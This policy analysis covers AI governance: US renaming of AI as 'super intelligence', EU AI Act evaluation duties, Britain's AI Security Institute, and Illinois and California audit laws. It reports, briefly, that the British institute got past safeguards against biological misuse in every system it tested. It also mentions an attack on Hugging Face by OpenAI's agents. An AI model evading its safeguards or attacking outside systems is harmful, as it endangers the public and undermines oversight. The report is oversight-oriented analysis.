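The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published this voluntary guide in January 2023 to help organisations find, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems.

The government had a point about some of the wording. The 2023 text advises organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. This is partly advice about hiring, and Americans disagree about it along party lines. An organisation can measure error rates for different demographic groups whatever its hiring policy, which is how NIST found large gaps between groups in face recognition. Defenders of the advice can reply that people with different backgrounds notice different failures.

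Removing "misinformation" from the framework would affect testing more. Companies use the framework as a checklist and may stop looking for a risk that is no longer on it. The administration distrusts the word because it believes earlier officials used it to justify censorship. But federal buyers are supposed to demand truthful answers, so they would still need tests for false ones under another name. A narrower phrase such as "false factual statements" would give evaluators something to count without reviving the dispute over censorship.

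A recommendation in the plan doesn't change the framework until NIST revises it, but the administration had already changed NIST's instructions to its outside research partners. In March 2025, Wired reported that a new agreement for these partners dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it asked for and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". The agreement didn't forbid research on fairness, but it gave researchers who wanted to work with the government a reason to choose another subject or describe the same work in different words.

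### The order to say "super intelligence"

Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 changes the government's vocabulary more openly. It tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and not to "acknowledge" the old term. The official reason, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, is that the new name conveys what today's systems can do. Trump had also complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times links the order to public opposition, citing a poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter controls on AI.

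The order leaves existing regulations, contracts and grants as they are. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, a legal analysis, concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers. That range could change if Congress adopts a new legal definition, which the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose.

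On the day of that deadline, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed on the stock market, would soon make the term mandatory. He was annoyed with a Fox News presenter who kept saying "artificial". According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he had written in October that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY". He didn't say whom the new requirement would cover, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. The SEC has no general power over how journalists or private citizens speak.

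The SEC could press listed companies to adopt the new term by issuing guidance and having its staff question those that used the old one, according to the Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and an analysis of its costs and benefits. When Trump asked the SEC in 2025 to end compulsory quarterly reports, Asianet Newsable's *Goodbye Quarterly Earnings?* reported that the change would need a majority vote of the commissioners and six to twelve months of public procedure. Quartz's *SEC to fast-track Trump’s plan to scrap quarterly earnings reports* reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was then warning against disclosure "driven by political fads", a phrase that anyone suing over the new term would probably quote.

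The First Amendment would be a larger obstacle. Courts generally let agencies require companies to disclose plain and uncontroversial facts. But in 2014 and again in 2015, a federal appeals court rejected part of an SEC rule, holding that the government could not force companies to say their products had not been found to be "conflict free", a label about minerals from war zones in and around Congo. "Super intelligence" is at least as contested, since many researchers would say that no such system exists.

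### When a required word changes what people can measure

A required word is merely branding if people can translate every statement into the new vocabulary and back without losing meaning. An agency that used to report 500 AI systems can now report 500 "super intelligence" systems, and a reader who knows about the order will understand that only the word has changed.

The translation fails when the new word already has another meaning. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) contrasts two stories about AI risk, one about a runaway superintelligence and the other about an ordinary commercial technology, and argues that only the second belongs in company filings. The planned requirement would make companies call the ordinary technology "super intelligence", the name from the first story. An investor who read that a bank had "deployed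 super intelligence" could not tell whether it had bought a spam filter or something far more powerful.

This would also make exaggeration harder to punish. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers for falsely claiming to use AI. A company that called a simple program "super intelligent" would normally risk a similar charge. If the SEC required the phrase, the company could reply that it had used the official term, and investigators would have to rely on its other statements about the product.

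A new legal definition could have a larger effect than the new name. Suppose a law requires agencies to report every AI system they use, and one agency uses 500, of which 20 are among the most advanced. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in that law with "super intelligence", defined as only the most advanced systems, the agency would report only those 20. It would still use the other 480, for example to screen benefit claims or sort job applications, but the public count would omit them. The 1954 Soviet definition of statistics similarly limited which tools economists could use.

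Congress could prevent this by keeping the old definition for existing duties and using the new one only in new laws. For a few years, agencies could also list the systems each definition covers, so outsiders could tell whether the count fell because the government was using less AI or only because the definition had changed.

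## Recognised standards and licensed auditors in Europe, Britain and the US states

The European Union, Britain and some American states want outsiders to be able to check advanced AI models, but none of them forbids rival tests. The EU gives official standing to evaluation methods, while Illinois and California regulate auditors. Britain runs a testing institute that has no legal power over developers.

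These arrangements are too new to have much of a record. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. The American audit rules take effect in 2028 and 2029.

### The EU's duty to test

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the model's training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

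Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Being standardised can conflict with being state of the art, because a protocol usually becomes standard after many people have used it, and by then the leading models may be too capable for it to test well, as happened with the coding benchmarks. Article 55 doesn't specify whether a provider should then prefer the standard test or the better one.

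A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice, following a harmonised standard, or offering "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. A harmonised standard gives the most protection because it creates a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. Under Article 55, following the code creates no such presumption, and providers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published.

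Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The drafters required evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible, and listed question sets, benchmarks, simulated attacks and trials with human volunteers among the possible methods. They did not choose an official test for any of the risks, which was sensible given how much results differ between these methods.

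### One developer and two ways to comply

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice and wants to sell a model capable of finding and exploiting software flaws sends the EU's AI Office a framework that sets out its risk thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. It tests the model with a harness good enough to match what a realistic attacker would use, and normally has independent evaluators test it too. It can skip the outside testing if the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Around the time of release, it reports the results to the AI Office, which checks whether the developer has followed the code.

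Suppose the developer doesn't sign the code, because it prefers a new method that looks for dangerous skills in the model's internal computations instead of its answers. It must persuade the Commission that this method is adequate, but Article 55 doesn't define "adequate" or give the Commission a deadline. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the differences, so the code serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The Commission added that providers outside the code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

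This can discourage new methods even if the Commission judges them fairly. Suppose a new method would save a developer €1 million compared with following the code, but a rejection would delay the release and cost €50 million. The method is worth using only if the chance of rejection is below 2%, and few lawyers would promise that for a method no official has seen. Officials must also keep the developer's documents confidential, so other developers may never learn why the Commission accepted or rejected a method.

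The developer can avoid the risk by following the code and also running its own method. The code's drafters encouraged this, saying that alternatives with equal or better safety should count as advances in the state of the art. But a small company may not be able to afford both.

The second route is therefore usable mainly by companies with plenty of money and lawyers. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's treatment of Meta's evaluations will be the best evidence so far of whether a large developer can comply with the act by other means.

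### Who writes the standards

Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the EU's harmonised standards. The experts on their committees are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the AI committee worked for companies or consultancies. These members often know the technology best, but some of them are writing rules that apply to their own employers.

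The standards are also late. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be delivered by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that date, and in November 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards as a reason for proposing to postpone the high-risk duties. The 2023 request did not cover tests of general-purpose models for systemic risk, so providers of those models will probably depend on the code for some time.

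If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. These create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A provider that uses another method must show that the method is at least equivalent. The Commission would then be judging alternatives to a method it had written, much as the NSA director both sets and applies the American threshold. But the Commission would have to publish its specifications, and the EU's courts could review its decisions.

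A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. A researcher who finds a flaw has to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object, or join a national committee and argue for a revision. Outsiders can at least read the standards, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024, in a case about toy safety, that the public interest required access to them because they form part of EU law.

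### Tests by the Commission itself

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to run its own evaluation of a model and enforce access to it, including its source code. It may do so when a provider's documents don't show whether the provider has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can also appoint outside experts. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

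This power could limit test shopping without making any test compulsory, because developers can't be sure the AI Office will use the tests they chose. But if the Office fined a provider, it would have to defend its result in court, so it may prefer familiar tests. These are easier to defend but also easier for developers to prepare for.

### Britain's testers without legal powers

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the safety claims the institute examines but did not affect which methods it could use. Researchers who consider discrimination more dangerous than cyberattacks can still study discrimination, but with less official help than before.

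The institute has about five times CAISI's budget, even counting CAISI's recent government loan, so it can try several methods at once and publish more about them. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations, which other institutes and developers have adopted. Sharing a tool makes results easier to compare. It also means many testers will repeat any mistake in the code, though anyone can examine the code and correct it.

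The institute's findings have led developers to fix their products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was becoming harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a method that worked for a wide range of biological questions on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The institute's earlier reports may have contributed to that 40-fold increase, but developers were also improving their safeguards for other reasons.

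The institute cannot demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer. A company that disliked a report could refuse access next time, which gives the institute a reason to avoid offending companies. But developers may be more willing to reveal weaknesses to testers who cannot punish them. If the institute gained the power to block releases, developers might become more reluctant, although it could then compel them to cooperate.

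### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

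The developer picks its own auditor without state approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules give some protection against bribery, but the act does little to prevent test shopping, because nothing in it stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

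Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking whether a company follows its stated procedures, but nobody has an equivalent for deciding whether a model is dangerous. The act mostly requires the first kind of check. The developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with that framework and with the act's other safety rules.

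Suppose two companies use the same cyber test. One promises extra safeguards for any model that completes 50% of the tasks, and the other promises them at 80%. Both then release models that complete 70%. The first company must add safeguards and the second need not, yet an auditor could find that both complied. Each company must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but the act requires no minimum level of participation.

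The act is stronger on publication. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy that describes the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, which will let outsiders compare auditors. The developer makes the redactions but must explain them, and the copy it must send to the state is also redacted. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

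A clean audit gives the developer no stated protection in court. A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 3%. The embarrassment of breaking the law may deter such a company more than the penalty.

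### Designated verifiers and registered auditors in California

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. Developers would have to hire one but could choose which. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed them. The private regulators could compete to find better methods, and the government would not have to choose a method itself.

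California's version is much weaker. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether they have the expertise and independence to qualify. Designated organisations must send the legislature an annual summary of their methods. But developers don't have to hire one, and the state sets no outcome by which to judge the organisations.

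Earlier versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a verifier's approval lost legal weight as the bill moved through the legislature. Suppose a certified model helps a thief empty someone's bank account, and the victim sues the developer. Under an early version, the developer could have used certification as an affirmative defence to defeat the claim. A later version would have created a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, leaving the victim to prove otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court weighs it with the other evidence.

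The enacted version suits a young science better than one in which a certificate decided the case, because developers would then have looked for the most lenient verifier. Legislators also dropped a plan for a state commission that would have written standards for assessing models. The commission was still in a June 2026 draft analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final wording leaves some doubt about which audits will count in court, because the agency's listed duties concern verifiers' qualifications more than the content of their tests.

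Senator Jerry McNerney's office presents his bill as a voluntary and flexible way to carry out a recommendation for independent evaluations from Governor Newsom's expert panel. BSA, a software industry group, called the scheme "premature" because California does not generally require companies to have their AI audited. The objection has some merit, since few auditors may apply for a designation that nobody needs. But if a legislature waits until audits are compulsory, developers will need qualified auditors before the state has decided how to recognise them. Illinois's audits may begin on the day California's criteria are due.

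CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a companion law that creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors pay a fee, describe their procedures and name any standards they use. The state does not assess their competence and must publish a statement that it does not endorse them. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. An academic who tests a public chatbot for her own research would not normally need to register, so rival methods can still develop outside the scheme.

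The legislature weakened one of the independence rules before it passed AB 1405. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars the people who carry out an audit from seeking or accepting such a job, but only while they are working on it. An auditor who hopes to join the company later still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Auditors must give their reports to the client, but the law does not require anyone to publish them.

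The state agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If fees covered the whole cost, each auditor would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year if 20 registered, or $25,000 to $50,000 if 200 did. Large accounting firms could afford the higher fees, but small technical groups might not, even though they are more likely to know how to test a model. Legislators have since changed the scheme, so the final cost may differ.

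### The federal draft

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal, because the largest developers would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department's testing centre. A federal licence would spare verifiers from registering separately in each state and make their credentials easier to compare. But a verifier whose methods the centre distrusted could lose the national market, whereas under state rules a verifier refused in California could still work in Illinois.

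Illinois's act allows for a milder outcome than the draft's override of state laws. Developers may follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits at least as strict as the act's. The White House accord of September 2026 would probably not meet that condition, because the companies can ignore it without penalty. MLex (2026) reported in September that federal legislation had stalled and that other states would probably follow California in 2027.

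### Competition between testers

| Regime | Who chooses the tester? | Who chooses the method? | What does passing achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer | The developer, within the code's criteria | Helps to demonstrate compliance |
| EU harmonised standard | Depends on the standard | Standards bodies | Presumption of conformity |
| British institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | The institute | Nothing in law |
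| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The auditor, within professional standards | Fulfils the duty to be audited |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | The verifier, once designated | Evidence in court |
| Federal draft | The developer, from a licensed list | Apparently the verifier | Fulfils the duty to hire a verifier |

Several testers with different methods can find more problems than one, and they bring expertise that governments struggle to hire. But in most of these schemes the developer chooses the tester, which can let through more dangerous models than a single test would. The main exception is the AI Office, which can run its own evaluations. Illinois and California could do something similar cheaply by having officials select a few published audits each year and pay a different auditor to repeat them.

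Independence can be hard to achieve even when nobody is seeking a lenient auditor. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Without the credits, a small non-profit might not have been able to investigate. The new laws forbid auditors from having conflicting financial interests, but it is unclear whether free credits would count. A public fund for computing costs would solve this more reliably than another disclosure rule.

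Developers could also capture the people who set the criteria. SB 813 requires California's working groups to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may expose a standard that favours one company's products, but they all benefit from a standard that is easy to pass. The safety experts will therefore matter most when the groups discuss how strict the criteria should be.

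Developers may find voluntary recognition hard to refuse. Once California has designated verifiers, a lawyer suing a developer could ask the jury why the company hadn't used one, and an insurer could charge more for going without. Governments can also extend a method's influence by adopting it from another jurisdiction. A separate bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly would accept a developer's safety protocol if the company agreed to be bound by the requirements adopted under the EU's article on codes of practice. This would save developers from doing the same work twice, but any danger the European code doesn't cover could also be missed in Illinois.
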